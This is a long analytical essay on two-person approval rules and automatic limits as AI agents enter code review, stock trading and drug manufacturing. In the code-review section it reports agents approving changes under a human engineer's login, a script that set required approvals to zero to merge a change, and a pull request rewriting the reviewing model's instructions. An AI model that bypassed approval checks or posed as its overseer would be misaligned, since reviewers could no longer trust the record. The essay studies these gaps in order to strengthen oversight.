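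Security auditors look for much the same thing. Under SOC 2, a standard for reporting on how companies protect customers' data, a company has to authorise, test and approve its changes. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that SOC 2 doesn't require two people. Companies offer a second person's approval because the evidence is easy to produce. GitHub, where many of them keep their code, records which account approved which version, and when. An auditor who accepts that record assumes that each account represents a person.

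### One pull request, three ways to count

Suppose Asha, a developer, asks an agent to change how her company's payment software matches suppliers' account numbers. The agent writes 400 lines and opens a pull request. Her colleague Ben is available to review it.

If an agent plus one human is enough, Asha can read the code, approve it and merge it. GitHub doesn't allow this for its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". Earlier GitHub wording makes clear that "your" refers to the person who asked Copilot for the change. SLSA's *Source*, a set of security requirements for software producers, also rules this out at its highest level, where two "trusted persons", both human, must agree to every change to a protected version of the code.

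If the rule requires two humans in addition to the agent, Asha and Ben both review the change. That satisfies SLSA, and Ben's approval satisfies GitHub if the company requires one approval. If the company requires two, it has to find a third person, because Asha's approval still doesn't count.

The remaining option is to count Asha as the author because she asked for the change, and to have Ben approve it. GitHub's rule allows this when a company requires one approval, even if Asha hasn't read any of the code. Under SLSA, the uploader and the reviewer can count as the two people, so whether Ben's approval is enough depends on whose account the agent used. If the agent used Asha's account, the record shows two people. If it used its own, the uploader isn't a person, and on a strict reading both Asha and Ben must review the change. A company that records the agent's part honestly therefore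 has to do more review than one that hides it behind Asha's name.

GitHub's exclusion covers only Copilot. If another maker's agent opens the pull request from its own account, the record doesn't show Asha as the author, so an ordinary rule against approving your own work won't stop her from approving it. Her company would need an extra rule to prevent that.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review. One example is Dependabot, which updates the outside components that a program uses. The exemption assumes that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent fits this assumption badly, because Asha largely decides what it writes even if she cannot alter the model.

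### An agent with the approver's password

All of this assumes that Ben gives his approval himself. Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, checked who had actually approved its code. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main version, excluding routine bot updates. All of them had passed their tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent logged in as Manji, and 57 of those 71 also showed signs of an agent's work.

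Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the 71 approvals whether anyone had looked.

Agents with Manji's login could also switch the rule off. On 29 September, before the company consistently enforced the rule, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji now proposes to give agents their own accounts, count only approvals from a list of named people, and let only people change the settings. The evidence comes from one startup with three engineers, and Manji was studying his own practice, but any company whose agents log in as its staff has the same weakness.

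### What Amazon says it changed

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was tightening approval after outages in its online shop. According to Rogelberg's summary of the report in *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), an internal email called for senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It also says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

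Amazon has confirmed that it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an outage in December 2025. Press reports blamed the outage on Amazon's Kiro agent, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The new requirement is a two-person rule for a dangerous kind of access, and it makes sense whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### More code, and uncertain scrutiny

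Agents can increase the number of changes much faster than a company can hire reviewers. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, and Manji cites a figure of over 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

Researchers disagree about whether people review agents' code less thoroughly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that public projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging, but pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people's did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people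 went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, which could mean that they read it more closely or that the code was worse.

The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer is treated as a reviewer, but less if the developer is treated as the author.

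Other agents already do much of the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), other agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agents' pull requests that received any review, and people alone reviewed 8.1%. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

At Bashi AI, the typical reviewer approved six or seven changes on a working day, compared with an agent's 5,000 actions. Even so, one of the two engineers told Manji that they read "a good part of the diff", the comparison of old and new code, "but not every line". Agents read the code line by line and drafted the reviews, and the engineer checked their findings. Both engineers said that their reviews mattered most when they tested the code against something outside it. One of them ran a test that had passed in the automatic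 checks and saw it fail three times out of five.

The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the changes without the fix.

### Can a second model be the second person?

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. In August 2026, GitHub also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub doesn't say in either announcement whether Copilot's approval would count on a change that Copilot wrote.

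The arguments for using a second model as the reviewer are its speed and steady attention. A Copilot review usually takes under 30 seconds, according to GitHub. Anthropic's automatic check, with its 89% catch rate, did as well late in a session as early on. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval with an agent's sign-off, backed by test results, security scans and a record of the agent's reasoning. It would keep human approval where a named person must be legally accountable.

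The main technical objection is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

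These percentages cover only cases where both models have failed. For a reviewer, we also need to know how often that happens. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the joint-miss formula, two such models would both be wrong in 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736 = 4.8% of cases, against 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

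People share blind spots too. The pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial had a correlation of about 0.5. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but if we accept a second nurse as a check, we can't reject a model for shared blind spots alone.

How much models' errors overlap also varies with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models' errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average when they judged the work of coding agents. A different model is probably a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical images and found that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

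*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. The correlation between the two models' misses works out at about 0.3. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, or 43%, which is a lot for a pair that is supposed to replace Ben, though the experiment was small and software decided which findings matched a planted error.

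It can also matter which model writes the code and which corrects it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Claude's corrections raised the share of Codex's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. Codex's corrections lowered the share of Claude's that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%, because Codex repaired three programs and broke 13. A reviewer that can only approve or reject code won't break a working program, though it may reject one. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact figures matter less than testing the particular pair in use.

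Better models could overcome the technical objection, but a model still wouldn't be accountable. Unlike a model, Ben can lose his job for approving a theft, and he may report Asha if she suggests one. Asha can also keep revising and resubmitting a dishonest change until the model accepts it, whereas Ben would want to know why she kept sending it back. The US Food and Drug Administration is similarly cautious in drug manufacturing, where it refuses to let equipment check itself.

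Asha may even be able to influence the model directly. GitHub says that when Copilot reviews a pull request, it takes the company's review instructions from the version that contains the proposed changes. Asha or her agent could therefore rewrite Copilot's instructions in the same pull request. Ben might notice the edit, but if Copilot's approval replaces his, no second person has to look at it.

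A company can still get most of the benefit by letting the model block a change but not supply the second approval. The drawback is that the model may raise many false alarms. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined abandoned pull requests that only review agents had reviewed, and for 12 of the 13 agents, fewer than 60% of the comments were useful on average. If the company can limit false alarms, Ben could leave most of the line-by-line reading to the model and spend his time running Asha's change on last month's invoices to see whether the money would have gone to the right suppliers.

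## Stock orders: automatic limits in place of approvals

Programs that trade shares can send hundreds of orders a second, so nobody can approve each one. American and European regulators require automatic limits instead. Software checks every order and rejects those that break a limit, while people approve the trading programs, set the limits and watch the results.

### The American market access rule

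Most investors can't send orders directly to a stock exchange, so they go through a broker. A large customer's computers may send orders over the broker's connection faster than the broker's staff could read them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to check these orders, and their own, before they reach the exchange.

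A US federal regulation, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is out of range, either individually or when added up over a short period. Other controls stop customers from trading securities that are off limits to them and keep out anyone the broker hasn't authorised.

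Suppose a broker allows a fund $10 million of outstanding trades, and the fund already has $9.5 million outstanding. If the fund's program sends an order for $1 million, the broker's software rejects it, but an order for $400,000 goes through. Nobody looks at either order or asks whether the purchase is a good idea.

The broker must keep the limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limits. The one exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is also a registered broker. Even then, the first broker remains responsible.

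The broker must review how well its controls work at least once a year. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers. One signature a year covers millions of orders, but it gives little assurance if the tests are poor or the limits are badly chosen. Some brokers still set unreasonable capital and credit limits and fail to document why they consider them reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

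### The EU rules, and where people remain

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) also governs how firms build and release trading programs. A firm must test a program away from live trading and check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. Someone designated by senior management must authorise its release. Before the release, the firm must limit the number of securities the program may trade, the number of exchanges it may use, and the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must also record who made each material change to the software and who approved it. The UK has the same rules in the FCA Handbook's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*.

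Once the program is running, software blocks orders with an unusual price, value or volume, and stops the program from sending too many messages. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, a throttle switches the system off until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm must also have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

The trader in charge of the program and a risk team that doesn't report to the trader must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Every year the firm assesses its programs and controls, and tests whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Risk staff write a report on the assessment, internal auditors audit it and senior managers approve it.

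The rules come closest to dual control when the software has blocked an order and the firm still wants to submit it. The firm may do so only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. Two parties therefore examine only a few suspicious orders, not the thousands that pass. This kind of procedure also addresses the problem in the Philadelphia drug trial, where a block delayed urgent treatment, although the regulation doesn't say how quickly the firm must decide.

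### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a mistake in updating SMARS cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and did not test Power Peg again. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

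Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The eighth server received 212 customer orders. From these, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

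Its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC found that Knight had some controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but too few on the orders SMARS sent out. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, so nothing stopped 212 orders from becoming millions. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically halt trading. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit, and at the average pace that morning, they would have passed it in about a second.

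Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no clear instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

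A second person could have helped most when Knight installed the code. Knight didn't require another technician to review the installation, and the SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server. Given the nurses' results, a second technician might also have missed it, but software could easily have compared the eight servers. Knight needed that one check before trading began, because no number of approvers could have kept up with the orders afterwards.

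The chief executive's certificate was defective too. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. He hadn't noticed this drafting error, and correct wording wouldn't have prevented anything. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements and also believed that Knight complied. None of the reviews behind the certificate had considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

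Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Ten years later, Citigroup had several of the automatic controls that Knight lacked, and they stopped most of a far larger error. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, its London-based firm, meant to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated.

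According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders.

The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had filled in a price of −1 per unit, so the total field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

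At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed soft warnings with notices of hard blocks. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the most useful warning would have been the one about the order's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list. It also didn't give the total, because of the missing data.

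The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order despite the override. A second window then showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it.

The checker's last screen in the Revlon payment showed no amount. This one showed an amount more than 3,000 times too large, so displaying the amount isn't enough if people are used to clicking through warnings. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had told the firm that these warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors had also found that nobody monitored whether overrides in this system were appropriate.

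| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected them | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading began, then automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
| Stayed open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The FCA counts 58 orders that the hard blocks stopped, while the PRA counts 65 hard-block alerts. The numbers probably differ because some orders broke two limits, one on value and one on the number of shares.

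The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, which gave the other controls time to work. At 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly, the trader saw that the desk's position was badly wrong. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, after several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries. An index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and the mistake cost the firm $48 million.

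The people assigned to monitor trading helped less. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

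### The missing limit

Both regulators concluded that the most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The firm had never added one for the European desk, where it would have stopped the entire $444 billion.

Another hard block compared each order with the share's average daily trading volume. It covered orders sent straight to an exchange but not those sent through the algorithm. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped everything if it had covered both routes.

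Some of the existing limits were too loose. The hard block on orders in a single share was set at $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the mistake. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. The regulators also criticised the warning window and the monitoring, and the PRA added that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one without following an order through all of them. The two fines came to about £61.6 million.

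The New York limit would have caught this error because the error was so large. The limit was $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would have let through an order for $580 million, ten times the intended amount. The European desk had a $100 million limit on the total, but only as a soft warning. Making that a hard block would catch more mistakes, but it would also stop more legitimate trades, and somebody would have to release each of them.

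### Who watches the limits

Automatic controls avoid the problem of tired reviewers, but they can stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's trading business asked its technology team to switch off some redundant checks. According to the PRA, a software bug meant that this also disabled a check for duplicate orders. That May the firm sent more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed, but Citigroup's monitoring teams didn't, because the disabled check raised no alerts. Staff needed another 18 minutes to stop the orders.

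People can also change limits without proper review. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes to a value limit in the system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know that. They made about three changes per working day, few enough for a second person to examine each one properly. Each change also affects every later order, so reviewing changes is a better use of that person's time than reviewing individual orders.

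### Actions without a price or size

A stock order is easy for software to check because it consists of a few standard facts: what to trade, how much, at what price and for whom. But many of an AI agent's actions have no number that measures the possible harm. A limit of 100 deletions would stop an agent from deleting 400 temporary files, which may do no damage, but would let it delete the only copy of a signed contract. Similarly, an email to one person can leak as much as an email to a thousand.

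Some of the trading controls don't depend on price or size. The EU's throttle only counts how often a strategy has run, and a company could count an agent's emails or deletions in the same way. It could also list folders that an agent may not touch, much as a broker lists restricted securities. A limit on the running total would catch the five £8,000 payments in the earlier example. But a single payment of ordinary size to the wrong account could pass all of these checks.

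Agents may also find gaps that trading programs would not look for. Citigroup's order reached the algorithm, where one of the hard blocks didn't apply, only because the trader had chosen that route. A coding agent that can't use one delete command may try another, so a block has to cover every way of doing the same thing.

Trading mistakes are also easier to reverse. Citigroup's $48 million loss was about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake, and Knight's loss was about 7% of its unwanted positions. Both losses were only partial because the firms could trade out of their positions, so it is reasonable to let orders through and halt trading once their total gets too high. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the company can't buy it back, so a limit that stops the agent after its third deletion comes too late.

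## Drug manufacturing: a machine as one of the two

Regulators of stock trading rely on automatic limits because nobody could approve each order. Drug factories work more slowly, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still requires two people for many steps in making a medicine. The FDA allows a machine to replace one of them by performing the step, but a person must check it.

### One person adds, another verifies

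Suppose a worker weighs out 5 kg of the active ingredient for a batch of tablets. A second person then examines the container to make sure that quality control has released the ingredient, that the weight matches the batch record and that the label is correct. One worker adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition. Section 211.101 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) contains the basic form of this rule. Similar rules cover the cleaning of major equipment and the calculation of yield, which is how much of the expected product a batch produced.

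Section 211.188 requires the batch record to identify who performed each significant step and who directly supervised or checked it. When factories began to use computers for these steps, manufacturers asked what to write if the "person" was a machine. FDA answered in a short guide, FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982), which it reissued in 1987 and still lists as final. When a computer performs, supervises or checks the steps, the manufacturer can comply by meeting three conditions:

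- It documents that the program contains adequate checks, and how well the program performs.
- It validates the program, which means producing evidence that the program reliably does what it should.
- It records specific checks of the initial step, any branching steps and the final step.

A branching step is a point where the program can take more than one path, such as drying a mixture for longer if it is still damp. In a process with 40 steps and two branches, the manufacturer would record checks at four points instead of 40.

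FDA added a test for computers that do the checking. The manufacturer has to show that the system looks for the same conditions a human would, and is at least as accurate. Both are needed because an electronic scale, for example, is far better than a person at detecting that a container is 20 grams short, but it can't detect that the powder is the wrong colour.

Anthropic's automatic check on its coding agent would easily pass the accuracy part for obviously dangerous commands, since it caught far more of them than human testers did. It is less clear whether the check examines the same conditions, because the programmer who set the task knows whether they intended a deletion.

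### The 2008 amendment

Manufacturers kept asking about automated steps, so FDA changed the regulations. It withdrew its first version in April 2008 after critical comments and published the final one that September as *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008). Under the new paragraph, 211.68(c), automated equipment can satisfy the two-person requirement if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". This applies to weighing and adding ingredients, calculating yields, cleaning equipment and other significant steps in the batch record. FDA said this had been its policy since 1978.

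This corresponds to an agent plus one human in the earlier payments example. FDA allows that human to be the machine's operator, so the same worker may start the equipment and check its work. In its 1982 guide, FDA wrote that the purpose of the batch record rule is to make sure that each step was performed properly and that a record shows it. An arrangement that guards well enough against mistakes in making tablets may still protect money poorly.

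Some commenters thought the proposal was too lax. They argued that a mistake in adding an ingredient is hard to detect afterwards and might reach patients before anyone noticed. FDA replied that a person would still have to check the step. That is true, but when a machine does the work, one person looks at it instead of two.

### The proposals FDA refused

Most of the other comments on this part of the rule asked FDA to give machines a larger role, and FDA rejected nearly all of those requests.

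| Who performs the step | Who checks it | Does FDA accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person | Yes |
| A machine | A person | Yes |
| A person | A machine | No |
| A machine | The same machine or another one | No |
| A validated machine | A person, who confirms only that the validation is current | No |

Several commenters argued that a fully automated system with real-time alarms didn't need a person, or that controlled systems could both perform a step and independently verify it. FDA replied, as it first had in 1995, that computers malfunction, and that a malfunction could destroy critical information or cause a serious error in a medicine that the company then sells. It had concluded in 1995 that no automated system could completely substitute for human oversight. In 2008 it acknowledged that safeguards had become more sophisticated but kept its view. It cited no error rates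 for machines or people, so this was a judgement about risk, not a finding that people check better.

FDA's reasoning is weakest on the reverse arrangement, in which a person does the work and a machine checks it. One commenter described a worker adding an ingredient by hand while a system scans the bar codes on the ingredient and the equipment to confirm they belong together. FDA accepted that such a system might be possible, but then repeated that people must verify the steps that automated systems perform, which doesn't address steps that people perform. A drug manufacturer can install the kind of scanner that ISMP prefers to a second nurse, but it still needs a second person to check the work.

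Another commenter proposed that validation should count as the check. The commenter argued that thorough software testing is more reliable than a person watching the process, and that the person need only confirm that the equipment is still validated. FDA agreed that validation was important but held that it could not replace checking how the equipment actually performed. Knight Capital's losses support FDA's position, since no test of Power Peg from before the 2005 code change would have revealed the fault.

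Commenters' best argument came from FDA's 1982 guide, which mentioned steps "performed, supervised or checked by a computerized system". One commenter took this to mean that a computer could do the checking if it was as good as a second person. In 2008, FDA disagreed, saying that the guide only explained how to identify "persons" in the batch record and that a person still had to record the checks. The commenter's reading was reasonable, since the guide includes a test for how well a computer checks a step. But FDA's explanation is more recent, and a manufacturer would be unwise to remove the last human based on the guide.

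### Does starting the machine count?

Two of FDA's other answers bear on whether the person who launches an agent counts as one of the two people.

When a laboratory tests a drug, one person signs for performing the test and a second reviews the records. Commenters asked FDA to accept a single reviewer when automated equipment runs the test. FDA refused because a person typically starts the test and checks that the right equipment is used and works properly. That person takes part in the test, so somebody else must review the records.

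FDA took a different view of automatic cleaning. A worker who selects a wash programme and starts it has not performed the cleaning and doesn't have to sign for it. The worker signs only after verifying that the machine cleaned the equipment properly.

FDA didn't state a general test, but how much the person does seems to matter. By its reasoning about laboratory work, a clerk who chooses an agent, sets its task and oversees its work has taken part, so a colleague must review the work. By its reasoning about cleaning, a clerk who only tells the agent to pay the week's invoices has not taken part and could check the payments. The second result is uncomfortable because that clerk could be the only person in the process.

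### Checking the machine instead of each result

The 2008 rule requires less work as well as fewer people. FDA first proposed that a person verify that the equipment performed its operations "accurately". Some commenters feared that workers would have to redo every calculation by hand, so FDA changed the wording and said it did not normally expect this.

Suppose a batch should produce 200 kg of tablets but produces 194 kg, a yield of 97%. Without automation, one person calculates the percentage and a second independently verifies it. If a computer calculates it, one person may either repeat the calculation or verify that the computer is working properly.

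FDA left the manufacturer to decide how often to check. It said the "level, nature, and frequency" of human verification would depend on how automated the process was and on the system and its controls. For biotech processes that add ingredients continuously over long periods, FDA expects a system of human oversight that can show whether the equipment is adding them correctly. It does not expect anyone to witness each addition. A neighbouring paragraph of the current regulations applies the same principle to data. According to eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, the manufacturer must base the degree and frequency of its input and output checks on the computer system's "complexity and reliability".

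The checker can't rely on the machine's report alone. Commenters pointed out that an operator's only evidence is often a message that a cleaning cycle finished without alarms. FDA agreed that such messages would normally be important evidence, but said that the manufacturer should establish how reliable they are and check them periodically. The manufacturer could test whether the alarm works, monitor how much cleaning fluid the machine uses, or examine the rinse. Like Citibank's reconciliation, the last two checks provide separate evidence of what happened. For a payments agent, the bank's record of money sent would be better evidence than the agent's summary.

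People also remain at both ends of the process. At the start, eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records* requires one person to prepare and sign the master production record, the recipe that every batch follows, and a second person to check it independently and sign it too. FDA did not include this document in the 2008 list of steps that equipment may perform. Checking it is a good use of a second person's time, because a mistake in it affects every batch rather than just one, as a weighing mistake would. At the end, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the company's quality control unit to review and approve all of a batch's production records before the batch is released.

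### Purolea's AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, used AI to write its master records. It made homeopathic products, including creams sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the company in October 2025 and sent its owner a warning letter in April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

Purolea told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, and nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. FDA cited this as a violation of the quality unit's duties under section 211.22(c). The company had also sold its products without validating how it made them. When inspectors pointed this out, it replied that it hadn't known validation was required because, in the words of FDA's letter, the AI agent "never told you it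 was required".

Purolea had stopped making drugs by then. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This is much stricter than FDA's treatment of a weighing machine, which lets the company decide how often to check. The difference is partly because the agents were writing the documents that control every batch. Purolea's quality unit had also failed at its basic duties. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. We can't infer from this letter that FDA would require a competent manufacturer to review every action of an agent that, say, schedules deliveries.

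The letter was FDA's first warning about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, thought the trouble was that nobody had reviewed the AI-drafted documents and nobody at the company knew enough to see what was wrong with them. She did not think that FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. The lack of knowledge is harder to fix than the lack of review. An owner who doesn't know that validation is a legal requirement could read and sign every page the agent wrote without noticing that validation was missing.

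### The EU's draft rules

European regulators haven't finished writing their rules specifically for AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectors, issued a six-page draft, *Annex 22*, in July 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments. In February the European Medicines Agency, or EMA (2026), expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. The text was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

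The draft covers AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models, the kind of AI behind today's agents, "should not be used" for critical work. For other work, a company may use them if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

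PIC/S links the amount of human review to the amount of testing. If a model only advises a person who makes the decision, the company may test the model less, but it must then define the person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". It must also keep records of the reviews, and it may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and on how thoroughly it has tested the model.

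This is a sensible trade only if the reviewers catch the errors that testing would have found. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose reviewers missed one. The company used an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from procedure) by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. Nobody noticed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk until the company compared several months of results. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, even to some deviations that should have been rated high.

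Besides saving time, looking at the machine's overall performance can therefore reveal errors that are invisible in any single result, however carefully somebody reads it.

The draft also contains a modern version of FDA's 1982 accuracy test. A company must set its standard for a model at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. It therefore has to know how well its people perform, which most organisations have never measured, according to Drapeau (2026) in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

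The ban on generative AI in critical work may not survive. Many commenters on the draft wanted to allow its use there, and EMA held a workshop in the summer of 2026 on how companies might control the risks. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions the agency put to experts, including how much human oversight companies would still need alongside automatic safeguards, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

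### Is an agent like a weighing machine?

Under a rule like FDA's, an AI agent would perform the actions, and one person would check that it was working properly instead of approving each action. The rule may not suit agents, though, because FDA wrote it for equipment that repeats a defined process, and an agent decides what to do from whatever it reads.

Drapeau points out that drug companies routinely validate biological tests whose results vary, and that the people in a factory vary too. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't set agents apart. Validation requires a company to know how much the results vary and to keep that variation within limits. It also assumes that the system in use is still close enough to the one the company tested for the old evidence to apply.

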